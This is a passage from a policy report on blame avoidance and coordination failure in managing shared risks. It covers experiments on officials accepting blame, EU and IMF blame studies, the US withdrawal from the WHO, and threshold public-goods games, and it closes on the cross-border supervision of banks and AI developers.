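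In one version of the bridge story, for example, state officials had known for years that the bridge was in poor condition and had done nothing. Every respondent read that the governor now promised to inspect the state's bridges and make repairs. A random third read only this promise from the governor. Another third also read that the governor accepted blame, and the rest also read that the governor denied responsibility and blamed the transport department. Respondents then said whether they approved of the governor's handling of the collapse and how likely they were to vote for the governor. Because the promise was the same for all three groups, any difference between them must have come from what the governor said about blame.

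Miller and Reeves found that accepting blame raised support for a governor, while deflecting it made no difference or lowered support. The pattern held when they varied the governor's party and the number of deaths, from none to 20. People thought better of the leadership of an official who accepted blame, which seems to explain much of the benefit.

Officials may deflect blame so often because they misjudge voters, as American legislators did on disaster preparedness. But real controversies also involve courts, party rivals and journalists, who can use an admission against the person who made it. In the bridge story, the governor blamed a department of the governor's own government, which is an unconvincing target; a foreign polluter might be a better one. Most importantly, the experiment begins after the collapse, when the public knows about it and critics already blame the governor. An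 official who has kept a danger off the agenda, or given it to a distant agency, may never have to choose between accepting blame and denying it. The results are therefore a good argument against deflecting blame after a disaster, but they provide little evidence about these earlier ways of avoiding it.

### Giving each risk an owner

Hood argues that blaming can be useful because it helps to establish who is responsible. The example of the three agencies shows why this could help prevention. The single agency acts because it expects all the blame, and if the public blamed it only a third as much, it would provide no protection. Resodihardjo's worry about inquiries suggests that blame can also do harm, since the fear that makes an agency careful beforehand can make its staff secretive afterwards. A government can ease this conflict by settling who is responsible for a danger before it arrives,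 so that an inquiry can spend less time searching for a culprit and more on what went wrong.

A national risk assessment is one way to do this. Officials list the dangers a country faces, score how likely and how harmful each is, and record who manages it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Forewarned Is Forearmed* (2025) describes the first government-wide assessment in an unnamed eastern European country. It revealed risks that no department was managing, and political leaders then made particular departments accountable for them. Ministries must now include risks in their annual planning and assign their analysis to named roles. The assessment also identified risks that would spread between sectors and so needed joint plans.

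The institute advises governments on these assessments and helped to run this one, so it has an interest in presenting the assessment as a success. Its evidence is its own account and a grateful letter from a senior official, neither of which shows that the country became safer. The finding that nobody was responsible for some risks is still believable, because a government has little reason to invent it. Poland's crisis plan, which left out river contamination, had a similar gap.

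Naming an owner can become another agency strategy. If a minister makes a small office responsible for epidemics but gives it no budget, the main effect is that the minister has someone to blame and dismiss when the response fails. In the worked example, the single agency acts only because it can afford to spend 4. With a budget of 2, it would face the full blame of 10 but still be unable to prevent the failure. An assessment therefore needs to record each owner's name, what it can spend and what it can order others to do. Even a well-funded owner has authority only at home. It can stockpile masks or test river water at the border, but it cannot close a leaking mine in the country upstream.

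## Blaming other governments and international organisations

Officials who have no one left to blame at home can blame those abroad. International organisations seem to be ideal targets because voters rarely know how they reach decisions, and their staff are too obscure to defend themselves well. Hood called the European Union the "non plus ultra for blame avoidance architecture" because every major player in it can blame every other. Some scholars suspect that governments hand over powers to international organisations partly to have someone to blame.

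When a joint policy fails, the public's ability to connect the failure with an official seems to depend on how the policy failed. If joint decisions always concealed who made them, cooperation would give officials less reason to protect the public, as the first section's five-country example suggested.

### When the public finds the culprit

In *European Blame Games*, Heinkelmann-Wild, Rittberger and colleagues studied ten EU policies widely seen as failures. They searched two serious newspapers, one progressive and one conservative, in each of Germany, France, Austria and Britain for statements in which a politician, journalist, expert or campaigner held somebody responsible. Then they counted the targets, which could be a specific government, a specific EU body such as the European Central Bank, or a vague collective such as "Brussels".

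They distinguish three types of failure. In a failure to act, the organisation adopts no policy because one or more members block it. In a failure to comply, it adopts a policy that members then disregard. In a failure to perform, it adopts a policy that does not solve the problem. A member that blocks or disregards a policy is easy to identify, and the other governments have good reason to name that member. But when a policy performs badly, most governments have agreed to it and few will admit they pushed for it.

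| EU failure | Type of failure | Blame statements | Share aimed at particular governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| No joint intervention in Libya's civil war, 2011 | To act | 100 | 57% |
| National climate plans too weak for the Paris Agreement | To comply | 130 | 53% |
| Weak sanctions on Russia after it annexed Crimea, 2014 | To perform | 197 | 31% |
| A carbon market that did too little to limit emissions | To perform | 147 | 14% |

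When a policy performs badly, critics can still blame a particular body if it clearly made the policy or carried it out. Critics of the European Central Bank's bond purchases during the euro crisis mostly blamed the bank, while critics of the emergency loans to indebted countries mostly blamed governments, especially Germany's. While the EU's border agency, Frontex, shared border control with national authorities, most blame for the deaths of migrants at sea went to "the EU" or its members in general. After a 2016 reform gave Frontex more powers, 42% of the blame went to particular EU bodies, above all Frontex. However, newspapers were by then also reporting allegations that Frontex was complicit in illegally turning migrants back, which would have drawn criticism however duties were divided. The British papers did not show the same change.

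Heinkelmann-Wild and colleagues conclude that blame tends to move towards those responsible, because opponents and journalists challenge implausible accusations. Their figures support a weaker claim. In the three cases where EU bodies were the main target, they received less than half of the blame (38% to 49%). The study also measures what serious newspapers print, which may differ from what voters think. In earlier surveys, Sara Hobolt and James Tilley found that citizens tend to hold the EU and national governments equally responsible, regardless of which made the decision.

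All ten failures were already public controversies, which also limits what they show about prevention. A government that quietly blocks a joint fund against a future danger causes no visible failure, so newspapers have little to report. Where a refusal would be noticed, governments have a reason to agree on a weak policy instead. A country that vetoes a strong policy takes the blame alone, but if a weak policy fails ten years later, the organisation will probably be blamed.

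### What blaming costs the government that does it

A government that blames an international organisation may soon need its help. Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim (2024), in *Perfect Scapegoats?*, call this dilemma the cooperation-contestation trade-off. Blaming the organisation distances the government from an unpopular policy, but it also makes the government a less credible partner and encourages voters to oppose cooperation that benefits the government. Defending the organisation protects those benefits but risks angering voters. The theory predicts that governments will defend an organisation when they depend on it heavily, and blame it when its policies cause them serious trouble at home.

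They tested this on the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble and demands unpopular reforms in return. They collected 824 statements about the IMF from 3,349 speeches by heads of government in seven borrowing countries between 1997 and 2023, and classified each statement as blaming, defending or neutral. Most were neutral, and leaders defended the IMF more often than they blamed it. Leaders whose countries had larger foreign debts or larger IMF loans defended it more.

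Left-wing leaders whose supporters hated the reforms blamed the IMF most. Argentina's president Néstor Kirchner blamed it in 43% of his statements about it in 2003 and in 74% in 2005, the year he refused a new programme. Governments that had inherited a programme also blamed the IMF more often, in 26% of their statements, compared with 8% for governments that had signed their country's programme themselves.

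These results support only half of the theory well. Dependence on the IMF made leaders more likely to defend it instead of staying neutral, but had no clear effect on how often they blamed it. The fear of losing cooperation may therefore produce more praise without preventing many attacks. Borrowers on the edge of default are also an extreme case, since few governments depend so heavily on any other organisation. The researchers expect rich democracies to blame international organisations more readily, because they need the help less and face elections.

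It is less clear that voters believe such accusations. *Is the IMF a Scapegoat?* (Abouharb, Brown and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 1,946 Kenyans read invented newspaper articles about tax rises and spending cuts. Those who read that the IMF had required the measures and left the government little choice blamed the IMF considerably more than other respondents did, but they blamed President William Ruto no less when they rated each one's responsibility separately. Their support for Ruto rose by at most about a tenth of a standard deviation, and roughly half of that gain disappeared if the article added that the opposition blamed the government. In a similar experiment in Pakistan, reported in *The Scapegoating Hypothesis Revisited* (Abouharb, Reinsberg and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2026), responsibility did not shift to the IMF, whether the government accused it or kept quiet and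 let others do so.

The models in earlier sections assumed that a foreign culprit or a second agency takes some of a fixed amount of blame, but the respondents in Kenya blamed more actors. When they had to choose between Ruto and the IMF, fewer of them chose Ruto, so the models may fit better when people must choose a single culprit. But a politician who attacks an international organisation may harm it without gaining much protection.

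### The United States, China and the WHO in 2020

The most damaging recent exchange of blame between governments began with Covid-19. Early in the pandemic, the political scientist Suisheng Zhao wrote in East Asia Forum that both the Chinese and American governments had failures to explain. China had suppressed early warnings, and its central government blamed local leaders and dismissed the party chief of Hubei, where the outbreak began. Once the virus was under control in China, a foreign ministry spokesman suggested that American soldiers had brought it to Wuhan during an international sports event.

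US President Donald Trump played down the threat of COVID-19 for more than a month after the World Health Organization (WHO), the UN's health agency, declared an emergency in January 2020. Under criticism at home, he blamed both China and the WHO, accusing the WHO of "severely mismanaging and covering up" the outbreak and of taking Chinese claims at face value. Other leaders defended the WHO, including New Zealand's prime minister, Jacinda Ardern, who said it had provided advice that governments could rely on.

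The dispute soon spread to other bodies. In 2014 the UN Security Council had declared the Ebola outbreak in West Africa a threat to international peace and helped set up an emergency mission. In March 2020 China, which then chaired the council, argued that a health matter lay outside the council's remit, while the United States wanted any resolution to record that the virus came from China. Estonia proposed a statement calling for "full transparency" from all countries, and China rejected it as a veiled accusation. The G7 group of rich democracies failed to issue a joint declaration because the American secretary of state, Mike Pompeo, insisted on the term "Wuhan virus". The Security Council did not adopt a resolution on the pandemic until July, and it mainly called for ceasefires.

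Trump suspended American payments to the WHO in April 2020 and gave notice of withdrawal in July. Joe Biden cancelled the withdrawal in January 2021. Trump restarted it when he returned to office in January 2025, and the United States declared its exit complete on 22 January 2026. The health department's announcement, *United States Completes WHO Withdrawal* (HHS, 2026), gave the WHO's "mishandling of the COVID-19 pandemic" as the first reason for leaving, followed by its failure to reform and its susceptibility to political influence.

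Investigators had limited success in China. In May 2020 China joined the other members of the WHO in asking for an impartial review of the response and research into the source of the virus. An international team visited Wuhan early in 2021, but the WHO's director-general, Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, said afterwards that its members had struggled to get raw data. That July China rejected a plan for a second phase that included laboratory audits. In June 2025 a later group of WHO advisers reported that China had still not supplied much of the information they had requested, and that they could not determine where the virus came from.

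### Where the dispute stands in 2026

The American withdrawal from the WHO is legally unfinished. CIDRAP's *US formally withdraws from World Health Organization, leaving debt* put the unpaid dues at $278 million, which the WHO says the United States must pay before it can leave. The State Department refused to pay. In February, Ahram Online's *WHO assembly to decide on US withdrawal in May* (2026) reported that Israel was the only one of the 34 members of the WHO's executive board to comment on the exit. In May, according to EMPHNET's *The Overlooked Decisions of the 79th World Health Assembly*, the full assembly suspended American voting rights for 2027 over the debt. The United States was absent from the assembly, which met during an Ebola emergency in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

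The withdrawal of the United States, its largest donor, has made the WHO much smaller. The WHO had already planned to reduce its two-year budget from $6.8 billion to $5.3 billion for 2026 and 2027, and according to eNCA's *WHO restructures, cuts budget after US withdrawal*, it then cut the plan to $4.2 billion. The remaining members agreed to raise their fees by 20%, which should bring in an extra $90 million a year, but the smaller budget was still $1.7 billion short.

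China has not filled the gap. It now pays the most in compulsory fees, although The Star's *Can China fill funding and leadership gaps after America quit the WHO?* (2026) reports that its voluntary donations remained low in 2025. In May 2025 China promised an extra $500 million over five years, but seventeen months later there was no public record of any payment, according to 林's article *美正式撤出WHO引爆預算崩盤 北京高調喊捐5億美元恐淪空頭支票* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site Newtalk.

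The blame of 2020 cannot explain all of this. In January 2026 the White House announced that it would leave or stop funding 66 international organisations, not all of which had a role in the pandemic (Devex, *Making sense of the US withdrawal from 66 international organizations*). The Carnegie Endowment (2026) finds open hostility to international institutions in the administration's national security strategy, though the administration treats some bodies differently from others. American officials may also sincerely believe that the WHO serves China. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., said so in a message to the World Health Assembly in May 2025 and invited other countries to help create new institutions (Health Policy Watch, *US Absence Casts Shadow Over ‘Historic’ World Health Assembly*). Still, Trump first tried to leave the WHO during the dispute over blame, long before the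 wider withdrawals. The accusations probably helped turn a general dislike of such bodies into a decision to leave the WHO.

### How blame makes the next agreement harder

The WHO dispute shows how this report's two causes of neglect, blame avoidance and coordination failure, are connected. When an official attacks a foreign partner to escape blame at home, it becomes harder for that official to cooperate with the partner afterwards.

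In the five-country example, the official agrees to joint action because the country's contribution, 30, is below the official's limit of 40. Suppose the official has spent the past year telling voters that the joint body lied to them, and that paying for it would now lose the official as much goodwill as another 15 of spending. The contribution is then politically equivalent to spending 45, so the official refuses, even though the nation would still gain 70 if all five countries took part.

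Heinkelmann-Wild, Hunter and Shim believe that something similar happened in the United States. They argue that Trump's attacks on the WHO helped him avoid blame among core supporters, but also weakened the response to the pandemic by making Americans more sceptical of the WHO's health advice. They warn of a vicious circle in which governments' attacks make an organisation less able to solve problems, so that governments have even less to lose by attacking it. The smaller WHO of 2026 fits this description, but it is weak evidence for a general rule because it is a single case and the American government had other reasons to leave.

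A later government can also reverse the damage, at least for a time. Biden rejoined the WHO within hours of taking office, which presumably did him little political harm because few Democratic voters had accepted Trump's account. Public blame makes cooperation politically harder mainly for politicians whose supporters believe it.

International organisations also defend themselves. Heinkelmann-Wild and Zangl argue in *No Defenseless Scapegoats!* that they sometimes ignore accusations, but at other times blur their own responsibility or attack member states. The WHO (2026) responded to the American exit by saying that it "makes both the United States and the world less safe". But the WHO also faces a version of the trade-off, because it relies on governments for information about outbreaks. If it had openly accused China in January 2020, it might have received even less information, but its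 caution gave its American critics a reasonable complaint.

### Whether naming a defaulter makes it comply

Silence also has drawbacks, because a state that hides an outbreak or stops paying its dues has less reason to change if nobody names it. Defenders of public blame can cite the European newspaper study, in which governments that blocked or disregarded a policy could not easily shift the blame to the EU. They can also point out that China accepted an international review in May 2020, when many governments were demanding one.

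But the newspaper study counted accusations and did not examine whether the accused governments changed their policies. China's acceptance of a review did not lead to full access. Accusers may also face retaliation. In April 2020 Australia called for an independent inquiry into the pandemic, and in May China imposed duties of about 80% on Australian barley. China said the duties were a response to unfair pricing and subsidies, but few Australians believed it. Fear of such retaliation may help explain why the WHO's executive board said so little about the American exit. Suspending a country's vote is also not much of a threat when its government says it has already left.

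How an accusation is framed may affect the result. In the European cases, critics usually described a government that broke the rules as a respectable member that had gone astray and should return, but described EU bodies as inherently unaccountable and in need of restraint. The American case against the WHO resembled the second description, and leaving was a natural conclusion. An accusation is more likely to bring compliance if it names a broken obligation that the accused can still meet, such as handing over patient records or paying a bill. The American demand that a Security Council resolution record the virus's Chinese origin did not identify anything China could put right, so China could only accept or block the text.

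## Why states leave protection to one another

Governments can fail to protect one another without quarrelling, as in the first section's five-country example. That example assumed that every country's effort adds the same amount to everybody's safety. This assumption does not hold for many dangers, and the way governments fail depends on how their efforts combine.

### Four ways of combining efforts

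Suppose three countries put 2, 5 and 8 units of effort into shared protection. Economists traditionally took the level of protection to be the total, 15. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, pointed out that it can also be the smallest effort, 2, or the largest, 8. Barrett (2007) sorted global public goods, which benefit every country whether or not it has contributed, in much the same way. Barrett also discussed mutual restraint, in which states agree not to do certain things.

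| How efforts combine | Protection reached when country i contributes xᵢ | Example | Typical way of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of all efforts | x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | Slowing climate change | Every country does too little |
| Smallest effort | min(x₁, …, xₙ) | Eradicating polio | One country cannot or will not keep up |
| Single best effort | max(x₁, …, xₙ) | Deflecting an asteroid | Each capable country waits for another |
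| Mutual restraint | Complete only if every country's forbidden acts equal 0 | Ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere | A country breaks the ban for gain or out of suspicion |

A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm wherever it comes from, so limiting climate change depends on countries' combined efforts, and each country can hope that others will make the cuts. A treaty does not prove that governments have overcome this temptation. *Transnational public goods* (Arce and Sandler, 2001) gives the example of the 1985 Helsinki Protocol, which required a 30% cut in sulphur emissions. On average, the countries involved had made two-thirds of that cut before the treaty was drafted.

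Hirshleifer's example of the smallest-effort rule was a dike around a circular island. The sea comes in at the lowest stretch, so islanders who neglect their own stretch are flooded along with everyone else, which makes free riding pointless. Hirshleifer concluded that, compared with the sum rule, under-provision should be much milder under the smallest-effort rule and worse under the best-effort rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) strongly confirmed both predictions.

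The dike example is encouraging only if every islander can build a dike. Polio can survive in a country whose government is too weak to vaccinate its children, and extra vaccination elsewhere cannot make up for that. Anomaly (2009), in a review of Barrett's book *Why Cooperate?*, notes that every country therefore has a reason to strengthen the weakest ones. But any donor's money can buy the vaccine, so the sum rule applies again among donors, and each may wait for the others to pay.

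A single country with the right missiles could save the whole world from an asteroid. In Anomaly's summary, Barrett thinks a country often has enough reason to provide such protection alone. This seems to contradict Hirshleifer's finding that the best-effort rule makes under-provision worse, but both can be right, depending on the cost. Suppose each of five countries would gain 100 from deflecting the asteroid. If the mission costs 60, any of them would pay for it when the others wouldn't. If it costs 150, none will act alone, although together they would gain 500.

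Even at a cost of 60, each country would prefer that another paid, much like the two agencies in the third section. The same standoff can arise when a second effort still helps a little. In one of Arce and Sandler's examples, two countries can each supply a unit of protection at a cost of 2. The first unit is worth 3 to each country, and the second adds only 1. If one country supplies a unit alone, it gets 1 and its partner gets 3. If both supply one, each gets 2, and if neither does, they get nothing. When each country decides independently, the only equilibrium in which both behave alike is for each to act half the time, which gives them 1.5 on average. If they let a coin toss decide who pays, they average 2, and the loser has no reason to back out because refusing would leave it with 0 instead of 1. Arce and Sandler argue that international bodies can help in this way without any power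 to punish. Governments that share a failing bank face a similar standoff, though their stakes are seldom so equal.

Unlike in the other cases, a country that breaks a rule of mutual restraint usually gains something by it. A government that tested a nuclear weapon in the atmosphere learned about its own weapons, while the fallout drifted over other countries too. France and China stayed out of the 1963 treaty against such tests and tested in the atmosphere for years afterward. A government that supports a ban may also break it because it suspects others of cheating.

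But not every ban is a public good. Anomaly criticises Barrett for treating bans on therapeutic cloning and genetic enhancement as if everybody would benefit from them, when many people might want the treatments. A government that refuses to join a ban may disagree about the harm, which also makes it harder to decide which class AI risks fall into.

### Free riding and coordination in formal terms

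Game theorists distinguish free riding from coordination failure using the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no country can gain by changing its own choice alone. Suppose each of N countries either gives or withholds, and let u(give, k) be what a country receives if it gives and k others also give.

In a free-riding problem, which game theorists call a prisoners' dilemma, u(withhold, k) is greater than u(give, k) for every k. Each country is always better off withholding, so the only equilibrium is for nobody to give. But u(give, N − 1) is greater than u(withhold, 0), so every country would be better off if all of them gave than if none did.

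In a coordination problem, universal giving is again better for everyone, but u(give, N − 1) is also greater than u(withhold, N − 1), so a country that expects all the others to give will give too. Since u(withhold, 0) is still greater than u(give, 0), a country that expects nobody else to give will withhold. Universal giving and universal withholding are both equilibria, and countries may end up in either.

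### A game with a threshold

Fear of a disaster can turn a free-riding problem into a coordination problem if countries know fairly precisely how much they must do to avoid the disaster. The trade restrictions in the first section can have the same effect.

Suppose ten countries can each supply up to 10 units of protection. Each unit costs its supplier 2 and returns 1 to every country, including the supplier. When no disaster is expected, a country loses 1 on every unit it supplies, so it supplies none. If every country supplied 10 units, each would pay 20 and receive 100.

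Now suppose that a disaster will cost each country 40 unless the total reaches 50 units. If every country gives 5, each pays 10, receives 50 and gains 40 overall. A country that withholds its 5 units saves 10 and forgoes 5 in returns, a net gain of 5, but it also brings on the disaster and loses 40, so no country wants to withhold when the others give. If no country is giving, a single country has no reason to start, because it can supply at most 10 units and would pay for them without preventing the disaster. Each country then loses 40. The outcome depends on what the countries expect each other to do, and exchanging promises may be enough to settle those expectations.

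The countries supply the first 50 units because they fear disaster. Above that threshold, each is again tempted to free ride, even though each would gain 80 if they supplied all 100.

Suppose next that nobody knows where the threshold is, only that it is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range of width W. The countries are safe if they supply enough to reach the top of the range. A country that then withholds one unit still saves 1, but raises the chance of disaster by 1/W, which adds an expected loss of 40/W.

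| Threshold | W | Gain from withholding one unit | Added expected loss | Can cooperation hold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somewhere from 40 to 60 | 20 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| Somewhere from 10 to 50 | 40 | 1 | 1 | Only just |
| Somewhere from 20 to 80 | 60 | 1 | 0.67 | No |

Cooperation can hold when W, the width of the range of possible thresholds, is below 40, and it collapses when W is above 40. If the threshold lies between 20 and 80, each country must contribute 8 units to ensure complete safety, which leaves each with a gain of 64. Yet each country can do a little better by withholding a unit, even after the others have done the same. Total contributions therefore fall to zero, and the disaster is certain. The average threshold is 50 both here and for the range of 40 to 60, where cooperation can hold.

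Uncertainty about the damage has no such effect. If the disaster might cause losses of anything from 20 to 60, with an average of 40, a country that cares only about the average loss would make the same calculation as before.

### What groups of students did

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested these predictions on 400 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany, in groups of ten. Each player could buy 10 chips at €0.10 each and 10 more at €1 each. Every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group, and everyone lost money if the group bought too few. Players first proposed a group total and pledged a contribution of their own, neither of which was binding, and then chose how much to contribute.

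Ten groups played each of four versions. The threshold was either fixed at 150 chips or equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200, and the loss was either fixed at €15 or anywhere from €10 to €20. The pledges in the following table are totals for a group of ten.

| What players did not know | Mean proposal | Mean pledges | Mean contributions | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
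| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Players who did not know the threshold proposed more than the other groups did but gave about half as much. In the questionnaire afterwards, they described their proposals as a way to get others to contribute. Only about a fifth gave as much as they had pledged, compared with 98% of those who knew the threshold. Most groups with an unknown threshold did not reach 100 chips, the lowest the threshold could be, so they paid for chips and were still certain to suffer the disaster.

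In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) compared five ranges for the tipping point, all with the same midpoint, to find where cooperation breaks down. In their theory, the dividing line is a range whose width equals the loss divided by the net cost of a unit. That width is 40 in the ten-country game, where the loss is 40 and the net cost is 1. In the experiment it is about 15.8 chips, because the loss is €15 and an expensive chip has a net cost of €0.95 (it costs €1 and returns €0.05 to its buyer).

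| Range of the threshold | Width | Groups certain to avoid disaster | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The results changed sharply where the theory predicts. When the range was 145 to 155 chips, the six groups that fell short of complete safety still had at least a 30% chance of escaping the disaster. When it was 140 to 160, only ten chips wider, all ten groups suffered the disaster.

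These results are less independent than they look. The figures for a threshold of exactly 150 and for the range of 100 to 200 match those of the 2012 study so closely that they seem to come from the same groups. *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2014) also appears to use results from those groups, and adds a version of the game with no threshold. Groups in that version gave 49 chips on average, compared with 77 when the threshold was uncertain. An uncertain threshold therefore led to higher contributions than no threshold, but not high enough to prevent the disaster in this game.

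### When nobody knows the odds

Governments rarely know how likely each value in a range is, a problem economists call ambiguity. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2014) studied it in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds*. In groups of six, students started with €40 each and could give €0, €2 or €4 in each of ten rounds. If the group's total fell short of the threshold, everyone lost 90% of the money they had left.

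Ten groups knew that the threshold was €120. Ten others knew that it was equally likely to be any multiple of €20 from zero to €240. For the last ten, a ball drawn at the end set the threshold. Another student, who did not know the purpose, had distributed 52 balls among the same values however they liked, so the groups did not know the odds. Average contributions fell from €121 with a known threshold to €101 with known odds and €83 with unknown odds. All ten groups gave at least €120 when they knew the threshold, compared with two when they knew only the odds and none when they knew neither.

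The groups that knew the odds did better than this suggests. With such a wide range, complete safety would have cost them everything they had, and a total of €100 gave the group its highest expected earnings. The further fall to €83 looks more like a failure, but it is less certain, because the difference between known and unknown odds is not statistically significant in regressions that also control for proposals and first-round giving.

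Early payments predicted later behaviour better than proposals did. Under ambiguity, the group that eventually gave the most, €118, gave €14 in the first round, while the group that gave the least, €26, gave €6. A government that wants others to follow may therefore achieve more by paying early than by calling for an ambitious target.

In other experiments, more uncertainty does not always reduce cooperation. In *Sharing Information and Threshold Ambiguity in Public Bads Prevention* (Tawhidul, Tanaka and Kotani, 2025), 400 Japanese students in groups of five chose whether to cooperate. Players cooperated 42% of the time when they knew the threshold, 32% when it could be any of three values with unknown odds, and 44% when it could be any of five. The researchers also cite theoretical work in which uncertainty raises contributions if the benefit at stake is large enough.

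These results do not necessarily contradict the Magdeburg ones. The Japanese students could not exchange pledges and changed groups every round, so they cooperated little even when they knew the threshold, which left little cooperation for uncertainty to reduce. In two further versions, players announced their guesses about the threshold before choosing, and cooperation fell to 22% with three possible values and 34% with five. Public speculation about where a danger lies could therefore reduce cooperation, at least when people cannot also agree on how to respond.

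### Whether a warning restores cooperation

If uncertainty is the problem, better science might solve it. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested this idea in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, using a game much like Dannenberg's with 240 people at an Australian university. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others at first knew only that it was between zero and $240, and after five rounds some of these groups unexpectedly learned that the range was narrower.

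| What players knew about the threshold | Mean total contribution | Mean chance of avoiding disaster |
|---|---|---|
| $120 throughout | $119 | 90% |
| $0 to $240 throughout | $101 | 42% |
| Narrowed to $84 to $156 | $109 | 38% |
| Narrowed to $108 to $132 | $124 | 61% |

The more precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. The chance of avoiding disaster also rose, from 42% to 61%, but this could be due to luck, since only ten groups played each version. The less precise warning made no reliable difference to contributions or to the chance of avoiding disaster.

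Only two of the ten groups with the more precise warning gave the $132 that would have made them safe, though this was just $22 a person. Hurlstone and colleagues find this worrying, but their own model predicts something very close to it. In the model, a group of self-interested players would stop at about $125 and accept a 30% risk, because beyond that point another dollar costs the giver more than it is worth to them. The groups averaged $124. The warning got them to give much more, but their members still left the last few dollars to one another.

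Hurlstone and colleagues suggest that a useful warning may have to locate the threshold to within a margin of between 10% and 30% of its value. It would be unwise to apply those percentages to a real danger, because in the theory the precision needed depends on the cost of a disaster and of each unit of protection, not on a percentage of the threshold. Every group given Barrett and Dannenberg's range of 135 to 165 failed, even though that range lay within 10% of its midpoint. A warning may also come too late, since the surest way to learn where a threshold lies is to get close to it.

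### From students to governments

Barrett and Dannenberg argue that countries would very likely act together to avoid a climate catastrophe if scientists could identify its threshold with certainty. That claim goes well beyond their evidence, which comes from an experiment in which students played for about €15. The players had equal means and faced equal losses, while countries differ greatly in both. The players also accepted the threshold because the experimenters guaranteed it, whereas a government that dislikes the cost of acting can dispute the science.

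Barrett and Dannenberg add that real climate negotiations have followed the pattern of their uncertain-threshold groups, with ambitious joint targets and pledges too small to meet them. This is true but is weak evidence about thresholds. In their version of the game with no threshold, only a third of the players gave as much as they had pledged, so ordinary free riding would produce a similar pattern.

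Another difference is that officials decide for other people. *Delegation and public pressure in a threshold public goods game* (İriş, Lee and Tavoni, 2019) examined this with 224 students in South Korea. In some groups, four individuals played for themselves. In others, four teams of three each elected a delegate to decide for the team, and the three members shared the earnings equally. Some delegates decided in a separate room, while others had their teammates sitting behind them and received a message from each about how much to give.

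The delegates in the separate room gave slightly less than individuals did, a difference that could be due to chance. Groups of delegates with teammates in the room gave about 51 laboratory dollars less in total than groups of individuals, when the average threshold was 240. These delegates tended to follow the less generous of the two messages. They did not face re-election, and their teammates stood to lose as much from the disaster as they did, so the only pressure on them came from a small audience. If ministers react to their voters in the same way, experiments on individuals probably overstate how much governments will contribute. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the messages from that of having teammates in the room.

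Other differences favour governments. Barrett (1999) describes decentralised decisions as "fatal to the collective good" in a prisoners' dilemma that players face only once, but governments deal with each other for decades and can reward or punish past behaviour. They can also change the rules, and Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the MARPOL treaty on pollution from ships, which set technical standards for oil tankers. Each country gains more from such a standard as more countries adopt it, so joining becomes a coordination problem.

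Clever design only partly explains such successes, however. Anomaly accepts Barrett's view that trade sanctions helped the Montreal Protocol succeed, and that the Kyoto Protocol, a 1997 climate treaty, encouraged free riding because it applied only to 38 wealthy countries. But Montreal was also much cheaper to join, because industry had inexpensive substitutes for ozone-damaging chemicals but not for fossil fuels.

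### An excuse that nobody can disprove

An uncertain threshold also makes it harder to hold anyone responsible afterwards. When countries know that they need 50 units and the total is 45 because one of them gave nothing, everybody can see whose fault the disaster was. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, two groups missed a known threshold, and in each a single player had given far less than promised.

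Now suppose that the threshold lies somewhere from 20 to 80, that each of the ten countries gives 3 units instead of the 8 needed for complete safety, and that the disaster happens. The countries learn only that the threshold was above 30. Each can correctly say that its own missing 5 units would probably have made no difference. The threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 80, so 5 more units would have had only a 5/50, or 10%, chance of preventing the disaster. But the ten countries' missing 50 units would together have prevented it for certain.

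For an official who fears blame, pointing to how little others contribute is a better excuse than most of those in earlier sections because it is true, and it can be used in advance. In a questionnaire that Dannenberg and colleagues gave their players, 3% of those who knew the threshold said they had given less than planned because others gave little, compared with 25% of those who knew only the odds and 40% of those who did not know even the odds. Most of these players were probably sincere, since they were anonymous and had no voters to satisfy. But an official could give the same reason insincerely, and the public would find it hard to tell.

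The excuse makes cooperation more fragile. Suppose the officials in the ten-country game feel the full cost of protection but give only 40% weight to its benefits at home, as in the first section's example. Withholding a unit then seems to save 1.6 instead of 1, because they count only 0.4 of the return their country gives up. The expected loss they consider falls from 40/W to 16/W. Cooperation now holds only if W is below 10. The range of 40 to 60 was narrow enough for officials who gave full weight to the national interest, but it is too wide for these officials. If uncertainty also makes blame harder to assign, the weight falls below 40%, and the range would have to be narrower still.

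Governments can remove part of the excuse by agreeing on what each country must contribute, not only on an outcome to avoid. The group may never know whose shortfall mattered, but anyone can check whether a player who promised 8 units delivered them. The experiments suggest that this is not enough without a penalty. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment, players knew that the whole group would see each contribution, identified by a letter instead of a name, yet most of those facing an unknown threshold gave less than they had pledged.

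## Who supervises a bank that works in many countries

Bank supervisors have spent half a century agreeing on each country's duties, and since 1992 their standards have let a country restrict or shut out foreign banks that are badly supervised at home. A bank with offices in several countries answers to the regulator where it is based, called the home authority, and to a host authority in each other country where it operates. The home authority can see the whole bank but works for the public of only one country, while a host authority may see only the local office even though a failure would hurt the people it works for. The same problem arises with any firm, such as an AI developer, that can do harm outside the country that regulates it.

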